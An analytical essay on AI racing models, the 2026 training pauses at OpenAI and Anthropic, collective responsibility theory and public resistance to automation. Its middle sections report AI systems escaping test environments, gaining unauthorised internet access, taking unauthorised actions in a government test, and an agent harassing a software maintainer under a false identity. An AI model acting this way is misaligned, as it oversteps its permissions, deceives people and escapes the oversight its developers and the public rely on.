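Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster.

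A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this equilibrium in small steps, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

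Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the danger rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry. Less enmity between teams lowers the risk a great deal. With five teams that know nothing about capability, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

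However, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Knowing everyone's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and capability matters little.

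The last row of the table is probably closest to today's industry, because AI companies publish their test results and try out each other's products. In that case the most capable team always wins, and its lead over the second team determines how careful it can be. Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. The leader can keep a safety level of 0.6 (0.3 ÷ 0.5) and still win. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would leave it with less than a 30% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the second team, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were only 0.1 ahead, it could keep a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

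In the model, a team could also refuse alone, but it would lose most of its chance of winning and barely reduce the overall risk. When five teams know nothing about capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.4. If one of them takes full precautions instead, its chance of winning drops from 20% to about 3%, and the overall risk falls only from 60% to 58%.

The result depends on the race ending when one team wins, with only the winner's precautions affecting the outcome. The gradual accounts have no such end point, so the model describes the race to each new generation of AI systems better than it describes a slow loss of control. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which is untrue of a safety measure that customers will pay for.

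Its warning about information should also be applied with care. A company in a stag hunt has to know whether its rivals are holding back, which is hard to check without learning something about how capable they are. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time, to help the industry agree on a common metric. Such figures could help companies in a stag hunt trust one another, although in the racing model they could make a leader with a close rival less careful.

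### Competition between states

Governments may face similar pressure. MacInnes and co-authors argue in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) that competition forces states to adopt effective practices. A state that rejects a practice that makes its rivals richer or stronger risks defeat or domination, whatever its rulers and citizens prefer. By this argument, a country that insisted on human officials and soldiers would eventually have to replace them with AI or submit to a country that had.

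*Technological change and the international system* finds that, over the past two hundred years, states adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. The changes in concentration came before the changes in adoption speed, and governments' policies to promote new technology were related to their worries about foreign competition. This is good evidence that competitive pressure exists. But a finding about average speed doesn't show that any particular country had no choice, or that a slower adopter would have been conquered.

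A practice also has to be effective before competition can make it compulsory. In 1969, President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries. The United States had nuclear weapons, and biological ones were of doubtful military use, so it gave up little by refusing. Nixon's decision did not stop the Soviet Union, which signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. Yet the treaty might have been harder to reach if the Americans had kept their programme. AI is harder to refuse because it is useful for almost everything, though a country that automates its army badly may end up weaker.

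### Who has more freedom than these models allow

The ten firms are identical, and the racing teams differ only in capability. Real companies and governments differ in more ways, and some of them can refuse with less loss or more effect than others.

A company with a clear lead can give up part of it to be more cautious. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So the leader has some freedom to slow down, but only for weeks or months, and its lead shrinks as it does.

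The supplier of something scarce is in a stronger position. If one of the ten firms refuses to automate, nine remain, but a supplier that all ten depend on can in effect refuse for all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines chipmakers need for the most advanced AI chips. The Dutch government has used this position by blocking sales of these machines to China, which couldn't buy them from a competitor but gained a strong reason to build its own. If ASML refused more widely, it would give up revenue and its shareholders would object, but it couldn't truthfully say that a rival would immediately take its place.

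Governments have the most freedom at home, since they can impose the charge that no firm can impose on itself. Abroad they compete with each other, as firms do, but a large state can still offer its rivals a deal and limit market access for those that break it.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, tested how far one company can slow down on its own. Four pauses or delays became public. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers its September pause, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) covers Anthropic's latest delay.

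| Company | What stopped | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold afterwards | The attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that the coming Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks |
| Anthropic, disclosed around the start of September | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
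| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A research model that gained internet access |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model | At least six weeks, until January | No incident, but a wish for better security and alignment |

None of these was a complete stop. Forlini reported that during its August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work. In late September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

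Anthropic also paused, but it is unclear whether it was following OpenAI. Four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused after all. It gave its own incidents as the reason, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. That pause lasted several weeks, so it may have begun before OpenAI announced one. Some people in the industry credited the employees' petition instead.

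The chief executives came closer to acting together on September 12, when Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI began its second pause eight days later, but in response to its own model's escape. Each pause in the table was one company's decision about its own systems.

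Both companies have acknowledged that they lose ground to competitors by slowing down. If nobody else slowed down, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. But the companies also had selfish reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without a pause. Nolan observed that the two companies, both preparing to go public, seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. In terms of the ten-firm game, they may have lost much less than 4 by refusing for two weeks, and perhaps nothing.

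### An agreement that may be illegal

Six or more of the ten firms could gain by refusing together. In September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google over something similar in federal court in California, as Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported. They allege that the public statements of September 12 amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

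*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company that slows down by itself. They also cite the July petition as a sign that the coordination had begun months earlier. If a court accepted their argument, companies could not legally refuse together, which could work, and could only refuse alone, which hurts a company most and achieves least. But rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly are doing what antitrust law exists to prevent, and a company could easily present an ordinary cartel as a safety measure. A court would first have to decide whether four executives who agree in public have made an agreement.

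Amodei had foreseen the problem, and in his essay he asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that companies needn't wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The two men disagreed about whether legal risk made cooperation impossible or only more hazardous.

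The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. The choice is then up to Congress and the President, who could set the rules without any agreement between rivals. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". He faced a recognisable question and had more power to change the result than any of the companies, so his answer can more plausibly be called a decision point than most of theirs.

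### How much a short pause proves

These pauses show that a large company can refuse, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work they considered valuable, and both were still among the industry's leaders afterwards. Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence because no incident forced it.

They are much weaker evidence about how much a company would lose by refusing. Few customers will leave over a two-week delay, and investors who expect training to resume have little reason to sell. A company can't estimate the losses from a two-year refusal by multiplying the losses from a two-week delay. In the racing model, a leader that gives up more than its lead loses the race, so the losses could rise suddenly.

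They also don't settle whether refusing changes the outcome. A pause can allow time for better safeguards, but the company then trains the next model. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against an AI race, told Axios that if humans want to remain in charge, "it will take more than a unilateral temporary pause". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, rather than ad hoc decisions.

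Whether a refusal by one company or country would be enough depends on how long the safety work takes. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that how large the danger is depends on people's choices, including whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back. Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a domestic slowdown probably can't be enough.

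Lifland also quotes Amodei as calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. So Amodei thinks his own company could refuse, but that getting everyone to refuse is infeasible.

Lifland would have the United States pause AI development as soon as possible, partly to persuade China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This plan works best if the two countries are in a stag hunt, where a visible sacrifice such as a pause can convince the other side that it is safe to hold back. In a prisoners' dilemma, China would welcome the pause and keep going unless an agreement penalized it for doing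 so.

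## Who is responsible when many people each contribute a little

If no company or country could prevent a loss of control by refusing alone, it may be hard to say who would be to blame for one. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, discusses the same difficulty in government, which he calls the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. He looks at what each official caused and chose, and at whether their excuses are any good. He rejects the two usual responses, which are to blame whoever was at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole.

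*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a book by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and others, defines the problem as a situation in which we can reasonably hold a group responsible, but none of its members, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Earlier, in 2012, van de Poel and his co-authors applied the problem to climate change, where a huge number of people each add a little to the harm. An E-International Relations essay quotes them on the possible conclusion that "nobody is (in some sense) responsible for climate change", and objects that this leads to paralysis.

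Responsibility can mean blame for what has happened or a duty to prevent future harm. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* illustrates the difference with a siege in which police marksmen shot a barrister. We can ask who is to blame for the barrister's death, and we can also ask who had the task of protecting bystanders and officers before anyone fired. It is too early to blame anyone for a loss of control that hasn't happened, but people can already decide whose job it is to prevent one.

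A forward-looking responsibility is also more than a duty. *The Food Warden*, following the philosopher Robert Goodin, explains that a duty requires someone to take a particular action, while a responsibility requires them to bring about a result. The director of the benefits office could have a duty to review its AI system after every fifty transfers without being responsible for keeping her staff able to run the service. In the accounts of gradual loss of control, many people do their duties well, but nobody is responsible for the combined result of their actions.

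### Conditions for blame

*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) gives the usual conditions for holding someone responsible for an outcome. The person's acts or omissions must have helped cause it, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Philosophers often add that the person must have done something wrong.

In the gradual accounts, different people fail different conditions for responsibility. A customer who switches to an automated bank contributes almost nothing to the final result. Christiano's police chief contributes a good deal, but by the later stages doesn't know why complaints are falling. Critch's managing director knows what she is buying and can say that competition forced her, though the threat of losing business is weaker than compulsion. Karnofsky's executive A has the weakest excuse of the four, because A helped build the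 model, had heard B's warning, and could at least have paid for better security.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse than it first seems. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* distinguishes people who see no duty to act because they don't believe the climate is changing from people who accept that it is but still see no duty. The police chief makes a factual mistake, like the first group, whereas A has heard the warning but thinks competition removes any duty to act on it. A factual mistake can also be a person's own fault, as when some of the people who approved Starbucks Korea's "tank" promotion did so without opening the attachments.

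Thompson argues that some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. By that standard, a police chief who lets one AI system both run the policing and supply the figures on it can't plead ignorance just because the trick was new.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused all the environmental harm from a massive oil spill, but particular people skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, no one person will have caused humanity's loss of control, but somebody will have signed the order that ended human review of benefit appeals. Narrower descriptions reveal some decisions that are hard to see in a gradual account. But Thompson accepts that even after we have blamed everyone for their own mistakes, the harm may be far larger than all of those mistakes together.

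### Measuring one person's responsibility

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think philosophers have been too quick to conclude that joint action leaves a shortfall in individual responsibility. A formal measure helps to check such claims. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(k + 1)

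where k is the smallest number of other choices that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's choice. Someone who was not a cause of the outcome at all scores 0.

Suppose Mr B wins an election 6–5. Each of his voters has a responsibility score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other voters who would have to switch sides before that voter's switch could make him lose. Any of his six voters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If he wins 11–0, five others would have to switch first, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

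In *AI 2027*, the committee's 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4 falls between these cases. If a tie would also have left Agent-4 running, one member of the majority would have to switch before another member's vote became decisive, so each of the six scores 1/2. If a tie would have stopped Agent-4, each of the six scores 1 because any one of them could have stopped it by switching.

Suppose a harm occurs if at least 12 of 20 firms automate, and all 20 do. One firm's choice would decide the outcome only if eight of the others did not automate, so each firm's responsibility score is 1/9.

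| Firms that automate | Does the harm occur? | Score of each firm that automates |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | No | None, as there is no harm |
| 12 | Yes | 1 |
| 13 | Yes | 1/2 |
| 16 | Yes | 1/5 |
| 20 | Yes | 1/9 |

The harm is the same in the last four rows, but when 12 firms automate, each could have prevented it alone, like each majority voter in a 6–5 vote, and when all 20 do, none could. A firm can therefore lower its own score by persuading others to automate, which is an uncomfortable result for a measure of responsibility. The scores add up to 12 when 12 firms automate and to about 2.2 when all 20 do. Because the total isn't fixed, a firm's low score doesn't mean that other firms are responsible for the rest.

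Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what people believed before they acted. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and none of them knows which one of their rifles has live bullets, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because that is the responsibility each could expect to bear. A firm might think it equally likely that 12 or 20 firms, including itself, will automate. Its degree of responsibility would be 1 in the first case and 1/9 in the second, so its degree of blame is the average, 5/9, even if all 20 then automate.

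A court may care more about what someone should have known than what they actually believed. In another of their examples, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The degree of blame is 0 based on the doctor's actual beliefs, but high based on what the medical literature and a blood pressure test would have revealed.

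Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally. The scores therefore don't reflect whether a firm could realistically have refused. They also depend on which changes we are willing to imagine. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter controls 1,000 votes, another has a single vote, and both support the winner. The second voter scores 1/2 if the first could have split the 1,000 votes evenly, because the single vote would have been decisive after such a split, but 0 if the first had to cast them as a block. Whether a small AI company shares responsibility with a dominant one can likewise depend on what we think the dominant one could have done.

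### The price of making one person responsible

One remedy would be to arrange decisions so that a single identifiable person or body is responsible for each outcome. Naumov and Tao (2025) proved what this requires in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*. Under their test, which is stricter than Chockler and Halpern's, you are responsible for an outcome only if at some point beforehand you could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. A procedure allows diffusion of responsibility if two or more participants can be responsible for the same outcome in this sense.

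In the first example, the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure, and each can blame the other.

Naumov and Tao prove two theorems about procedures that rule this out:

- **Two participants:** one of them must be a dictator, meaning that from the start this participant can bring about any of the possible outcomes, whatever the other does.
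- **Any number of participants:** the procedure must be an "elected dictatorship". Whichever way it goes, it reaches a point where one participant can choose freely among all the outcomes. This need not always be the same participant.

The idea behind the general proof is fairly simple. Whoever makes the last real choice is responsible, because they could have chosen differently. Anyone who could have ruled out the same outcome earlier is responsible too. Responsibility therefore falls on one person only if the earlier steps leave every outcome open to the last person. It can be shared even when there is a dictator. Congress can force either result on the bill, by refusing to pass it or by overriding a veto, yet the President shares responsibility when a veto stands.

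The theorems cover only decisions that people make one after another, each knowing every earlier step. Naumov and Tao point out that a majority vote on paper ballots avoids diffusion without a dictator. It does so by leaving nobody responsible in their sense, because even in a 6–5 vote, no voter could have guaranteed a different result whatever the others did. Chockler and Halpern, however, give each of the six majority voters the highest possible responsibility score.

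Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call this second problem a responsibility gap. The 20 firms are an example. When all of them automate, no firm could have prevented the harm alone at any point, whatever order they acted in, because the other 19 were more than enough to cause it. On this strict test, a typical gradual failure has no responsible firms, whereas the failed bill had two responsible bodies.

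The test can be too strict. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the prisoner dies and nobody is responsible under this test, because the board could not have saved the prisoner without the governor, and the governor could not overrule the board. Most people would still hold the board responsible, since its refusal made the execution certain. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge this as a different form of responsibility.

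Putting several choices under one authority can make that authority responsible for a harm that otherwise no one would be responsible for. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) describes three factories around three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of the two lakes beside it, and if two loads go into the same lake, the fish there die. When the factories choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee that all the fish survive. If they act in turn and one company owns the second and third to act, that company can always keep the three loads in separate lakes, so it is responsible if any fish die.

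For the 20 firms, the equivalent would be a regulator or treaty body with the power to stop the twelfth. This would make it clear who decides, but it would also concentrate power, and some critics of Kulveit's account already consider extreme concentration of power a likelier danger than the disempowerment of everyone. The word "dictatorship" overstates how concentrated power has to be. A society can give different questions to different bodies, such as a court for property rights and a regulator for the release of new models, and voters can later replace the people in charge. They can do so only while elections still have an effect, and under the gradual accounts elections may lose that effect.

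Mohsen and Naumov treat shared responsibility as a safeguard. They want at least k participants to be responsible for every harmful outcome, meaning that each of them could have prevented it alone. With k = 2, if one participant makes a mistake or goes rogue, another can still prevent the harm. In a six-factory version of their example, one AI agent chooses for the first three factories and another for the last three, and either can save all the fish. They prove that if any way of dividing up the decisions makes at least k participants responsible for every harmful outcome, some division among only k participants does too.

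Giving several parties a veto over a dangerous system makes mistakes easier to prevent but blame harder to assign. Suppose a developer, its customer and a regulator each have a veto. If the system goes ahead, all three are responsible, and each may have relied on the others to object. If only the regulator has a veto, everyone knows whom to blame, but nobody can correct the regulator's mistake. If the harm would be irreversible, a second veto is probably worth more than a clear answer about blame.

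Thompson's own remedy keeps the many participants but makes a few of them overseers. Investigators first separate individual mistakes from defects in the organisation's structure. The overseers then monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this, we know whom to blame, even if the next disaster has many causes. As a warning, he cites the commission on the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, which declined to blame individuals and wrote of a general "failure of imagination". People trying to redesign the government could not learn from its analysis which offices had failed to share information.

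This method relies on inquiries into failures, but no inquiry would follow a permanent loss of control. Overseers of AI would have to learn from smaller failures, such as the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026.

### The objection that one contribution makes no difference

Each of the 20 firms can truthfully say that the harm would have happened without it. The philosopher Derek Parfit answered this kind of defence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the case of the harmless torturers. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, and together they leave the victims in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

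His reply applies to the firms if they know, or should know, what the others are doing, but it doesn't settle which of them should have held back. Any nine firms could have prevented the harm by refusing together, because only 11 would have remained, but there is no reason to single out one group of nine over another.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that a contribution which probably changes nothing may still have a small chance of changing a great deal. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time 25 have sold. A shopper who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so on average each purchase leads the butcher to order one more chicken.

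Kagan's reasoning also applies to a firm that doesn't know what the other 19 will do. If it considers every number from 0 to 19 equally likely, there is a 1 in 20 chance that exactly 11 others will automate, in which case its own choice would determine whether the harm occurs. If the harm would cost society $1 billion, the expected cost of automating is $50 million, which a $20 million gain for the firm would not justify.

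The reply weakens as the firm becomes surer about its rivals. If it knows that all 19 will automate, its chance of being decisive is zero, and so is the expected harm. Parfit's argument still applies. The disagreement matters most where competition is fiercest, because a company there can be most confident that others will go ahead.

A case in *Being implicated* supports Parfit's side. A falling beam pins a man to the floor, and three passersby, unaware of each other, hear his cries and walk on. Two people could have moved the beam, but one could not have moved it or fetched help. None of the three could have saved him alone, yet it seems right to be indignant with each of them over his death. (Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each a score of 1/2.)

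The case also suggests that a contributor could try to get others to cooperate instead of refusing alone. According to *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, someone who tries this and meets no response doesn't belong to the group responsible for failing to act. A company that proposed an agreement, offered to accept inspections and found no partners would have a much better defence than one that never asked. A company usually gives up far less by asking than by refusing, so one that can't realistically stop alone still has a choice.

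### Who answers for an AI agent

AI systems that act on their own add more contributors, and sometimes hide them. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that better standards and audits cannot always make someone accountable, because in some arrangements nobody can explain what happened, submit to judgement and face the consequences. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they drew up 20 conditions that produce this situation. They found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified.

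The 17 conditions come from one system, which the researchers studied through public documents, so the number doesn't show how common the problem is. Their claim is also less bleak than the title. They hold that no effort can achieve accountability under the current arrangement, but people can change the arrangement. For example, a legislature could require every agent to have a registered operator, though this would somewhat reduce privacy and hinder open-source development. People can recognise the question of whether to allow anonymous agents, and answer it, before any harm occurs.

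The European Union's AI Act assigns different duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer who uses the system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). In the benefits office, one company might supply the model and another the software for handling claims, while the office would be the deployer.

An organisation that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. Under a 2026 amendment, the original provider must then hand over technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and give access for testing. It is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. This arrangement resembles Thompson's approach because it assigns tasks to identifiable organisations in advance. The high-risk rules will not apply until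 December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Gardhouse and colleagues still find a many-hands problem in the Act. The benefits office may have to manage risks it can't understand without information from the model's developer, and the developer can't foresee how the office will use the model. Companies that make the tools an agent relies on, such as a program for checking identities, often count as neither model providers nor system providers. The Act mostly leaves their cooperation to contracts, for which the EU's AI Office may draft voluntary terms.

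People harmed by a system cannot sue under the Act itself, though they may be able to use other EU laws. Enforcement therefore falls almost entirely on national authorities and the AI Office, which had about 125 staff in late 2025, many of them working on other tasks. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that ordinary monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret.

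The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control as one of four risks that providers of the most advanced models must assess. They have to consider how a model might fail to coordinate with other AI systems, or collude with them. But each provider assesses only its own models, and in accounts of gradual loss of control, every model could pass its assessment while thousands of organisations together delegated too much to AI.

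Gardhouse and colleagues write that governing interacting agents will require "ecosystem-level information that no single actor can obtain on its own". They suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report. That body could see more of the combined effect than any one company can, but legislators would still have to make it responsible for monitoring that effect and give it the power to act.

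## Public resistance as a source of decision points

Legislators are more likely to make someone responsible for the combined effects of AI if voters or unions demand it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that gradual accounts mostly leave out such demands. He focuses on the accounts by Kasirzadeh and Kulveit, and objects that every feedback in their scenarios makes matters worse. For example, people who lose their jobs to AI also lose some of the influence they could have used to resist further automation. But before they lose that influence, they might go on strike or vote for a party that promises to restrict AI, which would slow automation. Jedlička thinks that by leaving out such responses, both accounts treat society as passive.

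Jedlička overstates this a little. Kulveit and colleagues do consider unrest, but expect an automated state to suppress it. In Christiano's story, which Jedlička doesn't examine, the public pushes for reform and some governments slow AI down. These writers expect people to resist, but disagree with Jedlička about whether resistance could change the outcome.

### How one path could become several

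People act on what they believe is happening, even when they are wrong. Suppose a company dismisses 5,000 people after a bad investment. The dismissals may lead to a law against replacing workers with AI if the public blames AI, but probably won't if it blames the managers. Jedlička notes that the true cause may matter less than whom people blame. Two countries with the same technology and job losses could therefore respond differently.

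Beliefs have larger effects once people organise around them. Marx's prediction of a conflict between workers and capitalists gave workers' movements an ideology and their opponents something to organise against. People who lose work or autonomy to AI might form a resistance movement. Employees of AI companies, and others whose income depends on the industry's growth, might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to defend it. The resistance could win and bring strict limits on AI, or the loyalists could win and make dependence on it normal. Jedlička also considers a failed revolt, which might strengthen the existing order for decades.

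Countries will also respond differently because their institutions differ. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers better, while China's Communist Party controls companies and public debate. One region might therefore keep people in important roles while others automate them. Jedlička suggests that the EU's social protections could ease the tensions that job losses cause. The same protections could also weaken resistance, since people with secure incomes have less reason to protest.

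Psychological responses to AI could divide people within a single country. In a study that Jedlička cites, children bonded with non-verbal robots within days and used them as a source of security when separated from their mothers. People with such bonds may later defend AI systems politically. Others may resent a system that watches or directs them and feel what psychologists call "reactance", the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat. A robot carer could produce both responses in the same family.

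All this makes a single smooth decline less plausible, but it doesn't make a good outcome more likely. Jedlička gives no probabilities and leaves the question of when each mechanism becomes decisive to later research. He accepts that people could lose control gradually for a long time before they revolt, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

### Parliament and the width of railway tracks

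Jedlička also stresses path dependence. If early choices constrain later ones, a political decision at the right time could set the course of a whole industry. His example is the British Gauge Act of 1846, which he credits with settling the "gauge war" between railway companies.

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. Most British lines used George Stephenson's gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, but Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Western Railway with a gauge of about 7 feet, for speed and comfort. Wherever the two gauges met, passengers and goods had to change trains. Queen Victoria had to change twice on her way from the Isle of Wight to Balmoral, according to History Today's *The Battle of the Gauges*.

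In the debate of 16 June 1846, recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, Parliament knew it was deciding whether to convert the broad-gauge railway lines, and it had real alternatives. Sir George Clerk, speaking for the government, said that conversion would cost at least £1 million. He thought it unjust to charge companies whose lines Parliament had approved, and too expensive to charge the public. Henry Labouchere replied that he would accept that cost if he thought a single gauge was of paramount importance, but he did not think so, because competition between the two systems had improved the service. Both men supported a compromise that kept the existing broad gauge and restricted its spread.

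Parliament passed the Act that August. The *Railway Regulation (Gauge) Act, 1846*, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, required new passenger lines in Great Britain to use Stephenson's gauge. A company that broke the rule owed £10 per mile for every day the line remained, or £182,500 a year for a 50-mile line, and the government could tear up the track. But the Act exempted any railway whose own Act of Parliament specified a gauge.

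Brunel used this freedom to keep building. Twenty years later, the gauge still changed at about 30 stations. Companies kept laying broad-gauge track until around 1860, and workers converted the last of it in May 1892, 46 years after the Act, according to Network Rail's *Why the end of the gauge war didn’t standardise Britain’s railway* (2021).

The outcome may not have depended much on Parliament. By 1846, companies had already laid four times as many miles of Stephenson's gauge as of Brunel's. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) describes how the Great Western lost traffic and had to pay to move goods between trains, which gave it a commercial reason to convert. A few short lines with other gauges had converted as soon as the larger network reached them, though no law required it.

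American railways support the same conclusion. Jedlička largely credits the Union's victory in the Civil War for their common gauge, but Puffert explains it by growing long-distance traffic, cooperation between companies and mergers. The last 14 major lines with a different gauge, in the Southeast, agreed to convert together. In Britain, the Gauge Act probably did more to limit the contest between gauges than to settle it.

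An earlier choice had a larger effect than the vote in 1846. When Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, he kept the gauge of the mining lines he knew near Newcastle and added half an inch. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert thinks that if they had won, the line's gauge, and therefore the gauge that engineers copied across Britain and abroad, would almost certainly have been different. Stephenson gave no particular thought to which gauge was best, so by this report's test he did not face a decision point.

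AI developers may be making choices of this sort now. Jedlička calls them "foundational imprints", meaning early technical and organisational decisions, such as those about training data, that leave traces in later systems. A public campaign can force a vote on a question people have noticed, but by then engineers may have settled most of it by habit.

### The Luddites and the weavers of 1826

The Luddites had less success than the railway companies. From 1811, English textile workers smashed machines in organised raids to protest against low pay, child labour and poor-quality goods. Manufacturers went on installing machines despite the raids. Factory owners shot at protesters, Parliament increased the penalties for breaking machines, and the authorities executed some Luddites and transported others to penal colonies.

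In 1826, weavers in Lancashire rioted for three days against the power loom. A weaver could expect to earn six shillings a day in 1792, but by 1826 was earning less than six shillings a week. The riots did not stop the looms, but some manufacturers afterwards tried to introduce a minimum wage and asked the government to support it. The riots had therefore led to a decision point, though the weavers had no say in the decision. The government could have agreed, at some cost to the industry's profits, but it did not.

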